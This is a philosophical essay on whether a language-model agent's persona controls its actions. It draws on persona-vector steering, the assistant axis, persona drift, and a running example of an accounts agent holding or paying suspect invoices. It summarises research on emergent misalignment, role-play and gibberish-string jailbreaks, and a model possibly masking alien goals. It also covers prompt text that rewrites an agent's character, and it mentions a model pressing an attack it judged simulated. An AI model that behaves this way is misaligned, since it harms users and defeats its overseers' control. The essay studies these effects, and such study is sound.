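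They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person asks the model to think of an object and then tries to guess it. The model's answers are all consistent, but if the person gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits the answers just as well, because it never chose one at the start. If character works the same way, forty held invoices do not determine whether the accounts agent is playing an honest bookkeeper or a swindler building up trust.

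Shanahan and colleagues mention that the game is easy to fix by having the model write the object down in a hidden note. The accounts agent's working notes similarly record its verdict on an invoice. The researchers took no position on whether a model represents characters internally, and they were mainly describing models that had not yet been trained to be assistants.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published by Anthropic, takes a stronger view. It proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, when it learns to predict a vast body of text. Later training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, with each training example serving as evidence about what sort of character would answer that way. On this view, the Assistant's traits explain most of what the system does.

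They are unsure how complete this explanation is. The model may be a neutral simulator with no goals of its own, or it may have alien goals and use the Assistant as a mask. It is also possible that some simple mechanism switches between characters. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to answer as Bob whenever the subject comes up. The user would then be deceived even though neither character lies. An accounts agent that switched to a careless clerk near every deadline would be a similar case, and no character's judgement would explain when it switched.

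In an experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Assistant character's preferences affected words that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message that offered the model one task it was known to like and one it was known to dislike, and said that a coin toss would decide between them. They then had the model continue the user's message. In one version, it wrote "heads", which selected the task it liked, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The preference appeared across 50 versions with different tasks and sides of the coin, whereas the same model before its assistant training usually gave each side about 50%. Marks and colleagues think the Assistant's character may be leaking into other text, or the model itself may have come to have those preferences.

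In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers describes the thing we talk to as a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which leaves open whether it has real ones. He ties it to the thread of memory in a conversation, which makes it closest to a displayed character. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports his reasons for not identifying it with the weights or the hardware. The same weights behave so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs and desires fits all of their behavior, and successive replies in one conversation may come from different machines.

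Jonathan Birch objects that hardly anything except the transcript persists through a conversation, so the continuing conversational partner is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model stores internal results for each token and uses them when it processes later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at the 101st token uses 64,000 such links to earlier positions. The model could recompute these results from the transcript, so they are not a separate memory. But they are internal states that affect the next token, so the character a model displays could be more than a reader's summary of the text.

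Predicting a model's behaviour from its persona would not show that the persona causes the behaviour. *Fictionalism about Personas* accepts that everyday psychology is good at predicting what models do, but treats personas as fictional characters that the models generate. A better test is to change the persona and see whether the behaviour changes.

### Changing a trait from inside

As a model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations, which one can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In 2025 Chen and colleagues found that traits such as malice, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up correspond to directions in this space, which they called persona vectors. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a description of the trait in words. The researcher collects activations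 from responses that show the trait and responses that do not, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{no trait}}$$

Researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of this vector to its activations while it writes, replacing *h* with *h* + α*v*. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α suppresses it. To find a vector for the accounts agent's caution, they could record its activations while it acts as a careful bookkeeper, then as a careless one, and subtract the second set from the first. If adding the vector made the agent hold more doubtful payments, with the same prompt and weights, that would be evidence that an internal state corresponding to caution affects its commands.

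According to Marks and colleagues, Chen and colleagues found that system prompts, examples in the prompt and training all shift a model along the same vectors. So an assigned role and a trained character seem to work partly through the same internal states.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the assistant character inside three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). Each model answered 240 questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and also as the default assistant. The axis is the direction in a model's activations from the average role to the default assistant. Steering the models away from the assistant end made them more likely to stop identifying as AI systems. Qwen, prompted to act as a debugger, ordinarily gave its name as Qwen, but when steered this way it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade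 of experience.

Assigned roles had a large effect on conduct. Lu and colleagues used 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a role that would be likely to answer it. The models gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with at most 4.5% when they received only the questions. The researchers then checked how much of this effect depended on the axis by setting a minimum value for the activations along it:

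$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ measures how far the activations lie towards the assistant end, and τ is the minimum allowed. If τ is 5, a reading of 3 rises to 5 and a reading of 7 stays the same. Raising low readings in this way reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, with no overall loss on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, instruction-following and emotional understanding. The assistant character, or something close to it, therefore affected the answers across many wordings of the role and the request. Over 40% of the harmful answers remained, so the axis can't be the whole explanation.

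### Narrow training, broad effects

Training on one narrow task can change how a model behaves on many others. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o became broadly malicious after they trained it on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions unrelated to code, and 6% of the time on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. When the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

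The persona selection account can explain that difference, whereas the code itself cannot, because it was almost the same in both cases. Somebody who secretly puts security holes in a customer's program is probably malicious or careless, while somebody who writes them for a class is probably a teacher.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the internal state responsible. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's activations into features. From 2.1 million features in GPT-4o, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training on bad advice, and steered the model with each. The feature with the strongest effect is usually most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious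 answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in the models trained on bad advice.

The change in the feature's activity also predicted misalignment, perfectly separating the aligned models from the misaligned ones in the comparison. The activity rose noticeably even when only 5% of the training data was bad, although models trained on that mixture still scored zero for misalignment. Models trained on much more bad data did misbehave.

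The word "toxic" does not fully describe these models. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made them recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, whereas strengthening a sarcasm feature caused factual errors. Training on good examples also generalised across subjects. After 35 training steps on correct health advice, the model that had first been trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.5% of the time.

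In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) separated the effect of the speaker's character from the effect of the words. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B the same response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Because the response was identical, any difference in the activations came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf did this for four unrelated subjects, and the resulting sets of directions overlapped by 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, where random sets would overlap by about 0.0008.

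Removing these directions from the activations throughout training on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Removing the same number of random directions during training changed nothing. But Nadaf did not reproduce the effect of presenting insecure code as teaching material. Models trained on the plain insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the educational version. The best argument for explaining emergent misalignment by character may therefore hold for GPT-4o but not for this smaller model.

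In all these experiments, changing the model's character changed how likely it was to give a bad answer but did not determine what it would write. Even on Betley and colleagues' eight selected questions, four answers in five were not misaligned. The effect also varies with the question. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on a question before the bad training could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

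### How stable the assistant character is

A character that changes during a conversation is a poor guide to what an agent will do next. Lu and colleagues ran 100 conversations on each of four topics with each of their models, with another model playing the user. The models stayed near the assistant end of the axis in conversations about coding or writing, but drifted away when the user described emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. In one conversation, Qwen encouraged a user's growing delusion about AI consciousness, telling the user, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". When the researchers replayed the user's messages with the minimum in place, Qwen answered more cautiously.

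The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the previous one. The character the model displayed was therefore more like a reaction to the latest message than a lasting mood, although that message partly reflected the earlier conversation.

Drift made harmful behavior more likely but predicted it only moderately well. A model's position on the axis after one reply explained roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in how often it answered a harmful question next. The angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant persona, but models playing a demon gave more harmful answers.

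*ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models from ten organisations in long coding sessions. Some drifted substantially, whereas the models Lu and colleagues tested, none of them frontier models, had stayed stable in much shorter coding conversations. Neither the model's family nor whether it was a reasoning model predicted the size of the drift. Condensing the conversation into a summary did not reliably undo the drift, but a single anchor for the assistant character largely restored the intended manner. The drift was mostly in tone and in how models presented their identity, so an accounts agent might drift in these ways and still hold every doubtful invoice.

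Assigned roles can fade quickly. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Li and colleagues that Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. They suspected that the system prompt loses influence as the conversation grows, according to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026). *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) discusses a failure in which a persona was no longer in the system-level instructions but remained visible in the conversation. A company that relies on an AI agent to act as a scrupulous bookkeeper should probably keep that role in the system prompt rather than count on forty careful decisions in the transcript to preserve it.

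### Whether a direction is just another low-level state

A sceptic could accept these results and still deny that the persona caused the model's behaviour. Steering changes numbers inside the model, so the experiments may show only that a low-level state affects the output.

These directions are much less detailed than the states they summarise. In Nadaf's model, a layer's activations for one token are 5,120 numbers, and the persona directions for one subject fix only four combinations of them. A huge number of activation patterns therefore give the same reading, much as many patterns of firing neurons give the same average rate. The directions also stay similar when the weights change. Models trained separately on bad medical, financial and sporting advice shared a direction with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for Nadaf's control. This is some evidence that the link between the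 direction and the behaviour is realization-insensitive.

A direction is still better thought of as part of what realizes a trait than as a whole character. Steering can still serve as a test, since we can change a trait only by changing what realizes it. Citing the character as well is useful because it helps us predict other things about the model. For example, we would expect reckless advice about sport and insecure code to have something in common inside the model, and Nadaf found that they do.

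Sometimes a lower-level mechanism explains a model's behaviour better than its persona does. Researchers have found strings of near-gibberish that make models comply with harmful requests, and it is hard to imagine a character whom such a string would persuade. Marks and colleagues think these strings exploit faults in the model, and compare their effect to getting a story's author drunk. They also asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. It concluded in its reasoning that this was correct, answered "No", and then corrected itself. They attribute the wrong answer, which the Assistant's character does not explain, to a strong bias towards "No" on simple questions of this kind.

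### What else steering changes

Steering can also disturb much more than the trait it targets. Nadaf's method of preventing broad misalignment also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour it was being trained on. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) examined the features that misalignment training had changed most. Most had no apparent connection with alignment, and many concerned conversation structure or particular tokens. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that some traits interfere with each other when combined, and concluded that one should not think of persona vectors as sliders.

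The random controls and the unchanged test scores show that the effects did not come from general damage to the model. But steering might still have changed something other than the trait that happened to produce the same answers. Suppose a company tries two vectors, both supposed to make its accounts agent more cautious. (The figures are invented.)

| | Holds after judging the invoice fraudulent | Holds after judging it genuine | Difference |
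|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 80% | 10% | 70 points |
| Vector A | 97% | 12% | 85 points |
| Vector B | 97% | 75% | 22 points |

If the company counted only the fraudulent payments that the agent stopped, the two vectors would look equally good. But vector A makes the agent's commands follow its judgement more closely, while vector B makes it more like the stuck agent, which holds every payment. Most of the steering experiments measured how harmful the answers were, which is like counting only the stopped fraud.

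They also mostly scored what models wrote in conversation, and an agent may talk differently from how it acts. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) describes a way to measure the two separately. The method steers a model towards a trait, such as generosity, in economic games. It then records both the model's choices, such as how many dollars it shares with another player, and how strongly its words express the trait. A model steered towards generosity might only sound more generous while giving away the same amount.

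## Whether the argument for group agents carries over from weights to persona

The steering experiments suggest that a persona can affect what a model does. But the model's computations produce every token, so a sceptic can still object that nothing is left for the persona to control. Pettit answered a similar objection about companies by arguing that a group's judgement can program for an act that a member carries out. If his answer carries over, the persona's judgement is related to the model's computations in the same way that a board's judgement is related to what its staff do.

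| | Company | Accounts agent |
|---|---|---|
| The judgement | The board decides to install a safety device | The persona concludes that the invoice is fraudulent |
| What carries it out | The manager sends the order | A computation gives "hold" a high score, and the software draws it |
| What could have carried it out instead | A deputy sends the order | Different internal activity, after differently worded notes, also leads to "hold" |
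| What makes the act likely | Procedures and job descriptions | Training and the system prompt |

The manager corresponds to the computation the model performs on one occasion. The manager cannot correspond to the weights, because they are the same whether the agent holds the payment or releases it. The weights are more like the skills and habits of the whole staff.

The agent's judgement programs for a hold only if whatever realizes that judgement on that occasion produces the hold. This is the easiest of Pettit's requirements to doubt. An agent might settle on "hold" as soon as it reads the misspelt address, then write notes to match. Perrier and Bennett warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answers. The company could check by reversing the verdict in the notes and seeing whether the command changes.

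Researchers have found at least one clear case of a state inside a model that forms before an action and directs it. Beckmann and Butlin describe work by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, in which Claude had to write a line that rhymed with one ending in "grab it". A feature for "rabbit" became active before Claude began the new line, which then ended in that word. When Lindsey's team suppressed the feature, Claude ended the line with "habit" instead. The aim of rhyming worked much as a board's decision does on Pettit's account, since it would have led to one suitable word or another.

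### No rival among the weights

Pettit's puzzle arose because a company's members control their own actions. He contrasts human groups with a swarm of bees. When a swarm needs a new home, scouts inspect hollow trees and dance to recruit other scouts to the ones they have found. The swarm prepares to leave once about 20 or 30 scouts are at one site together. Most scouts visit only one site, so hardly any bee compares the options. No bee competes with the swarm for whatever control it has over its choice.

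A weight is a number, and a step in the computation is little more than a multiplication, so neither can judge that a payment is wrong or refuse to make it. For a company, Pettit had to claim that a group and an individual can both control the same action. He would not need that claim for the accounts agent, because nothing at the lower level is in control.

This removes an objection, but it does not show that the persona is in control. A thunderstorm has no rivals among its raindrops either.

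There could also be a rival inside the model that is neither a weight nor the persona. Marks and colleagues left open the possibility that a model has alien goals and uses the Assistant as a mask, in which case the model would control the persona. Some evidence suggests otherwise. Beckmann and Butlin discuss a 2026 study by Gilg and colleagues, who found a direction in a model's activations that tracks how much it likes a task. For the default assistant, the reading was high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email. When the model took on an evil persona, the reading for phishing became high. So the direction tracked the preferences of whichever persona was active, and did not reveal a second set that stayed the same across personas. A hidden agent's preferences might still be represented elsewhere in the model.

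An assigned role may be too shallow to count as a controller. Beckmann and Butlin cite an experiment in which the helpful assistant still refused harmful requests while playing the villain Voldemort, whereas a model in which researchers had induced the same character more deeply did not refuse. A system prompt that tells the accounts agent to be a scrupulous bookkeeper may likewise produce only a shallow role. In that case, the assistant character is in control and is doing bookkeeping as its job.

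Pettit's puzzle applies in its original form if the agent is a team. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an AI assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to improve a slow internet connection, and also consults other companies' models. Each copy can read, judge and act. If a copy breaks into a neighbour's network, its relation to the team is much like an employee's to a firm, and we would need Pettit's full argument to credit both the copy and the team with control.

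### What takes the place of deputies

A firm can count on its decisions being carried out partly because somebody else will act if the manager does not. When the accounts agent draws "release" after judging an invoice fraudulent, no deputy steps in, and the software sends the money. Many computations could lead to a hold, which makes a hold likely, but they can't correct the draw once it has been made.

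Reasoning, checking and repetition can partly replace a deputy if they happen before the command takes effect. Perrier and Bennett accept that step-by-step reasoning and planning modules have made agents much more reliable, but argue that a single contradictory token can still ruin a plan. They do not estimate how often that happens. Reasoning can also make matters worse, as it apparently did when Mythos 5 grew more confident that its victim was simulated as its attack went on.

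Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues' results suggest that their GPT-5 agent's success rate would be about twenty percentage points higher with ten attempts at each task than with one, if it could always recognise a success and try again after a failure. An accounts agent can't try again once the money has gone, but the company could ask for a second opinion before sending it.

Suppose the agent pays an invoice only if two separate runs from the same prompt both issue "release". Out of 1,000 fraudulent invoices, ten contain phrasing that always fools the agent, and each of the other 990 has a 4% chance of getting through on any one run. A single run per invoice would pay about 50 of them. Requiring two runs would cut that to about 12, including the ten with the misleading phrasing. The second run prevents most of the errors that arise by chance, but it can't prevent those that come from a shared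 weakness, because both runs use the same weights and process the same text, like deputies who would all make the same mistake as the manager.

A different model would be a better deputy, and so would a colleague who phones the supplier. If the company arranges the call, the improvement in control belongs to the company, but if the agent itself decides that an invoice is doubtful enough to need a call, the improvement is partly the agent's.

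### Whether a new prompt brings a new controller

A company's decisions also last because its constitution lasts. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) describes something similar in agents that post on an AI-only social network. Files that set out an agent's identity come first in every prompt and shape everything it writes afterwards. These files are weaker than a constitution because they work only because the model continues from them, whereas directors and courts can enforce a company's rules against an employee who ignores them. The files also weren't designed as a safety mechanism.

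Removing such a text can change which character is acting without visibly changing the agent's behavior. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* reports experiments in which agents that lost the system prompt maintaining their persona could revert to the model's default identity while behaving as before. A rich conversation could sustain the persona for a while, but it could lapse in a short, automated one. An accounts agent has mostly short, automated exchanges, so its bookkeeper persona might lapse early on. The company would not notice as long as the default assistant also held doubtful invoices.

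In that case, the default assistant would have judged each invoice and acted on its judgement, so control would not have been lost, just as a firm does not lose control of its accounts when one bookkeeper replaces another. But the company would be wrong about which character to credit for the holds, and about how the agent would behave where the two characters differ.

Most changes of wording do not replace the controller. The company could check whether a particular change has done so by comparing the agent's judgements over many cases. Suppose it shortens the system prompt and runs 500 old invoices under both versions, several times each to allow for sampling. If the usual verdict differs on only six close cases, the same bookkeeper is probably still making the decisions. If the agent now approves any invoice from a supplier who writes politely, the new prompt has produced a character with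 different ideas about what counts as a reason.

The text of a conversation does not entirely determine which character is present. Beckmann and Butlin gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which its side had drifted into claims of consciousness. They left the words alone but shifted the internal results that the model had stored for its own replies towards the assistant character. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a "language model" every time with it. The experiment was small and preliminary, but it suggests that a persona lasts partly because earlier internal states affect later ones. Such a persona is a better candidate for a controller than one that a reader merely infers from the transcript.

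### Which thing is in control

One set of weights can run thousands of conversations at once, each with a different persona. Suppose forty copies of the accounts agent are working on Monday and one of them pays the thief. Beckmann and Butlin set out six candidates for the individual behind a model's behaviour, some of them from Chalmers.

| Candidate | What it is | What paid the thief, on this view |
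|---|---|---|
| Model | The abstract function that the weights define | The same thing that writes poems for somebody else |
| Physical instance | The hardware running the model | Some chips, perhaps in several cities, that were also serving strangers |
| Virtual instance | The model as it runs in one conversation | One copy out of the forty |
| Thread | A series of virtual instances that take over one conversation from each other | The same copy, even if the provider switched models halfway through |
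| Instance-persona | The part of a virtual instance in which one persona is active | That copy, but only while it had that persona |
| Model-persona | The mechanisms in a model that produce one persona wherever it appears | The persona that all forty copies share |

Beckmann and Butlin think the virtual instance and the two persona views are the strongest, and they do not choose between them. The control condition narrows the choice for a single payment, because the thing in control must be the one whose judgement led to the command, and the other 39 copies never read the invoice. The model-persona is more relevant when the company decides whether to keep using this bookkeeper, since a flaw in the persona would affect every copy.

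The virtual instance and the instance-persona give different results if the persona changes between the judgement and the command. Suppose a careful persona writes that the invoice is fraudulent, and a careless one then pays it. On the instance-persona view, one individual judged and another acted, so nobody acted against their own judgement, whereas on the virtual-instance view a single individual did. Beckmann and Butlin compare this with Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character changed drastically after an iron rod went through his head. People usually regard him as the same man. The virtual instance seems the better choice because the careless persona still has access to everything the careful one concluded. Beckmann and Butlin also found that while Qwen was processing the user's words, the reading for the assistant character hardly depended on which persona had been replying. A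 persona that is active only while the model writes would be absent when the model reads the invoice.

List's simpler answer is that free will belongs to the whole AI system and not to the device it runs on, just as we credit a person with free will and not the person's brain. On this view, neither the chips nor the weights are in control by themselves. The software that draws tokens is presumably part of the system too, so a random draw is not an outside force that takes the choice away from the agent. But List's answer does not settle where one system ends and the next begins when forty copies share weights, tools and perhaps a memory.

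Perrier and Bennett doubt that language-model agents are stable enough to be agents in the normal sense. They think an agent must be identifiable, continue from moment to moment, persist from one session to the next, and be largely free of contradictions. People meet these conditions because they have bodies and unified minds, and corporations because they exist within stable legal practices. A language-model agent has neither kind of support. The model keeps no record between calls, its outputs are partly random, small changes of wording can alter its goals, and it receives information about its surroundings only as text. Adding a memory helps, but the memory is more text in the prompt. If two agents share a model and part of a memory, it may be unclear whether they are two agents or one.

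Perrier and Bennett consider the reply that people and companies vary too. They answer that a person persists however anyone describes them, whereas changing the description of a language-model agent can change the agent. They also suspect that developers could not remove the instability without making the models less versatile.

Much of this concerns persistence from one session to the next, but control over a single payment requires far less. The agent only has to last from its verdict to its command, which may take a second or two, and over that time its stored internal results connect each token to the earlier ones. Perrier and Bennett also wrote that researchers could not reliably identify agent-like behaviour in a model's activations, which looks too pessimistic given the later work on personas. Their argument is stronger for responsibility over time. If the company wants to blame its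 agent on Friday for a payment made on Monday, it has to be the same agent on both days, and a new session with an edited prompt may not be.

The law might supply the missing stability. Arbel and colleagues propose an "A-corp", a company with human owners and AI managers. An action would count as the A-corp's only if it carried the company's digital certificate. The managers would have reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals, because otherwise they could lose money and computing power, and badly organised A-corps would run out of both.

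An A-corp could keep its identity while the models inside it were replaced. But Arbel and colleagues expect it to obey the law mainly to avoid paying damages, even if none of the AIs running it cared about the law. That would make the A-corp easier to deter, but it would not give it control in List and Pettit's sense, which requires choices based on judgements of value.

### Developers, operators and users

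Nothing at a lower level competes with the persona for control, but people outside the system may. Developers train the model. The operator (the company that deploys the agent) writes the system prompt, chooses the tools and sometimes sets the temperature. Users and suppliers write much of the remaining text.

In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) use "operators" differently, to mean members who contribute directly to a group's decisions and actions. They call people who only make those actions possible, such as designers and regulators, "enablers". Companies have both, while fully autonomous machines have only enablers. On this definition, the company that deploys the accounts agent is an enabler, since nobody there approves each payment. But it is unusually close to the agent's decisions, because its instructions are part of the model's input each time.

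Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that people start, supervise and manage what such machines do, so we should see the two as collaborating. List replies that an agent that acts only when someone prompts it still makes choices while active, and compares it to a hibernating animal. Starting an agent is different from making its choices, but a system prompt usually does much more than start it.

Suppose the operator tells the accounts agent to favour speed, and to hold an invoice only if it is certain of fraud. The agent writes that an invoice is probably but not certainly fraudulent, and pays it. Pettit distinguishes the source of a deed from its enactor. The operator is the source, because its instruction made it very likely that whichever copy received the invoice would pay, and the operator is fit to be held responsible for that, like the firm that voted to switch off its alarm. The agent is the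 enactor, like the site manager. But the agent has both roles in Pettit's scheme, because it carries out the operator's decision and its own judgement programs for what its computations do.

The agent shares the responsibility if its own judgement could have led it to refuse. If it stops and alerts a colleague when an instruction is plainly wrong, it probably had enough control to do so here. If it would follow any instruction, the operator was using a tool. Human staff differ, so a firm that wants something repugnant done risks some of them refusing. Forty copies of one agent are likely to respond in much the same way, so the operator has more control over them than over human staff if they are obedient, and less if they are not.

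The operator can also influence the result without giving any instruction. If it raises the temperature, for example, it is responsible for making a stray "release" more likely, even though the agent is not to blame if one occurs. If a fraudster forges a confirmation from the bank, the agent may have judged reasonably on the evidence it had, and both it and the operator may have an excuse.

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) assigns more responsibility to the software that coordinates the model and its tools, which it treats as a proxy for the intentions of the software's author or designer. The paper makes this software responsible for rejecting false results from tools. Assigning the software this duty may be sensible, but doing so does not give it the capacity to perform the duty.

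Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think people can often be indirectly to blame for harm because they could have prevented it earlier. They care more about what they call control gaps, in which an agent's power to cause things exceeds its moral control over them. People have a duty to close these gaps by making the agent capable of moral control, keeping it under meaningful human control, or using safety engineering or social control. By this standard, an operator that lets an agent pay €18,400 on a single unchecked command is at fault even if the agent has never made a mistake.

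### Persuasion, instruction and manipulation

A human bookkeeper can usually tell a colleague's argument from a manager's instruction, and both are quite unlike hypnosis. For the accounts agent, arguments, instructions and attempts to manipulate its character can all arrive as text in one prompt, so one has to distinguish them by how they affect its judgement. An argument offers reasons for the agent to weigh. An instruction also gives it a reason, because the operator has some authority over how it does its job, but the agent can still weigh that reason against others. Manipulation changes its choice by bypassing or disabling its capacity to weigh reasons.

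One test for this is whether the agent still responds to evidence afterwards. Suppose a supplier's email leads a bookkeeping agent to pay an invoice. The company then runs the agent 100 more times with the same email and a note from the bank stating that the account belongs to somebody else. If the agent withholds the payment in 97 runs, the email persuaded it, perhaps dishonestly, but left its judgement working. If it withholds the payment in only ten, the email probably did something other than offer a reason, perhaps using hidden text to make the agent act as a careless clerk.

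Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, distinguishes limits on what someone can choose from interference with their ability to choose. Suppose X secretly ensures that Y can only do things that harm Z. Y may still be responsible for damaging Z's reputation, if Y really wanted to do that. But if X has tampered with Y's mind so that Y cannot conceive of doing anything but harm Z, Y is not responsible. An operator that removes the "hold" command limits the accounts agent's options, whereas a fraudster who rewrites its persona interferes with its ability to choose.

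Courtenage also argues that design resembles covert manipulation, because designers determine a machine's beliefs and desires to serve their purposes. People design companies too, but Courtenage exempts companies because they depend on human members who have free will, and machines have no such members. The lack of lower-level agents made the accounts agent's case look easier than a company's, but for Courtenage it is why the machine cannot be responsible.

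This objection is more convincing if responsibility depends on an agent's past. *Group Responsibility and Historicism* explains that historicists think it partly does, while structuralists think only the agent's psychological structure at the time of the act matters, at least for direct responsibility. List and Pettit's control condition concerns what an agent is able to do when it chooses, so it fits structuralism better. A historicist could grant that the accounts agent has this ability and add a condition about where its values came from.

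Courtenage also allows that a machine might be responsible if its design were abstract enough to leave it sufficient freedom. It is unclear whether current models qualify. Developers deliberately give the assistant character a set of values, but they do not decide in advance what it will conclude about an invoice whose sender's address is one letter off. Similarly, a child's honest acts are the child's own even if the parents taught the child to be honest, though parents cannot test and retrain a child as developers can a model.

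Changing an agent's character while it works threatens its control more than designing that character beforehand. Hess thought people could hardly ever impose a belief on a company against its commitments, but a fraudster might do this to a badly protected AI agent with one sentence. If the resulting careless clerk is a new individual, as the instance-persona view implies, the fraudster has not manipulated anyone, because the clerk is acting on the only values it has ever had. It is more natural to say that the fraudster corrupted the existing agent, which is another reason to prefer the virtual-instance view.

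### Conditions for the parallel

Pettit's defence of group control carries over to a particular choice by a language-model agent if four conditions hold:

- The persona's judgement is a state inside the model that leads to the command. If the notes are written for show, or a hidden agent is using the persona as a mask, the persona is not in control.
- The command would follow from that judgement under nearly all the wordings and random draws that the agent is likely to meet, and a different judgement would have led to a different command. The small Llama model that nearly always chose "(B)" does not meet this condition.
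- The individual that made the judgement is still there to act on it. A change of persona between the notes and the command may break this connection, and switching to another model halfway through probably does.
- Nobody outside has bypassed the agent's judgement or removed the option it judged best. An agent whose operator has deleted the "hold" command does not control whether it pays.

An accounts agent with a stable system prompt and a good check on payments before they go out could meet all four for ordinary invoices. The same weights might fail to meet them an hour later, in a long conversation with a user who is trying to talk the model into a different character. Control, or the lack of it, is therefore a property of the agent in a particular setting rather than of the model in general.
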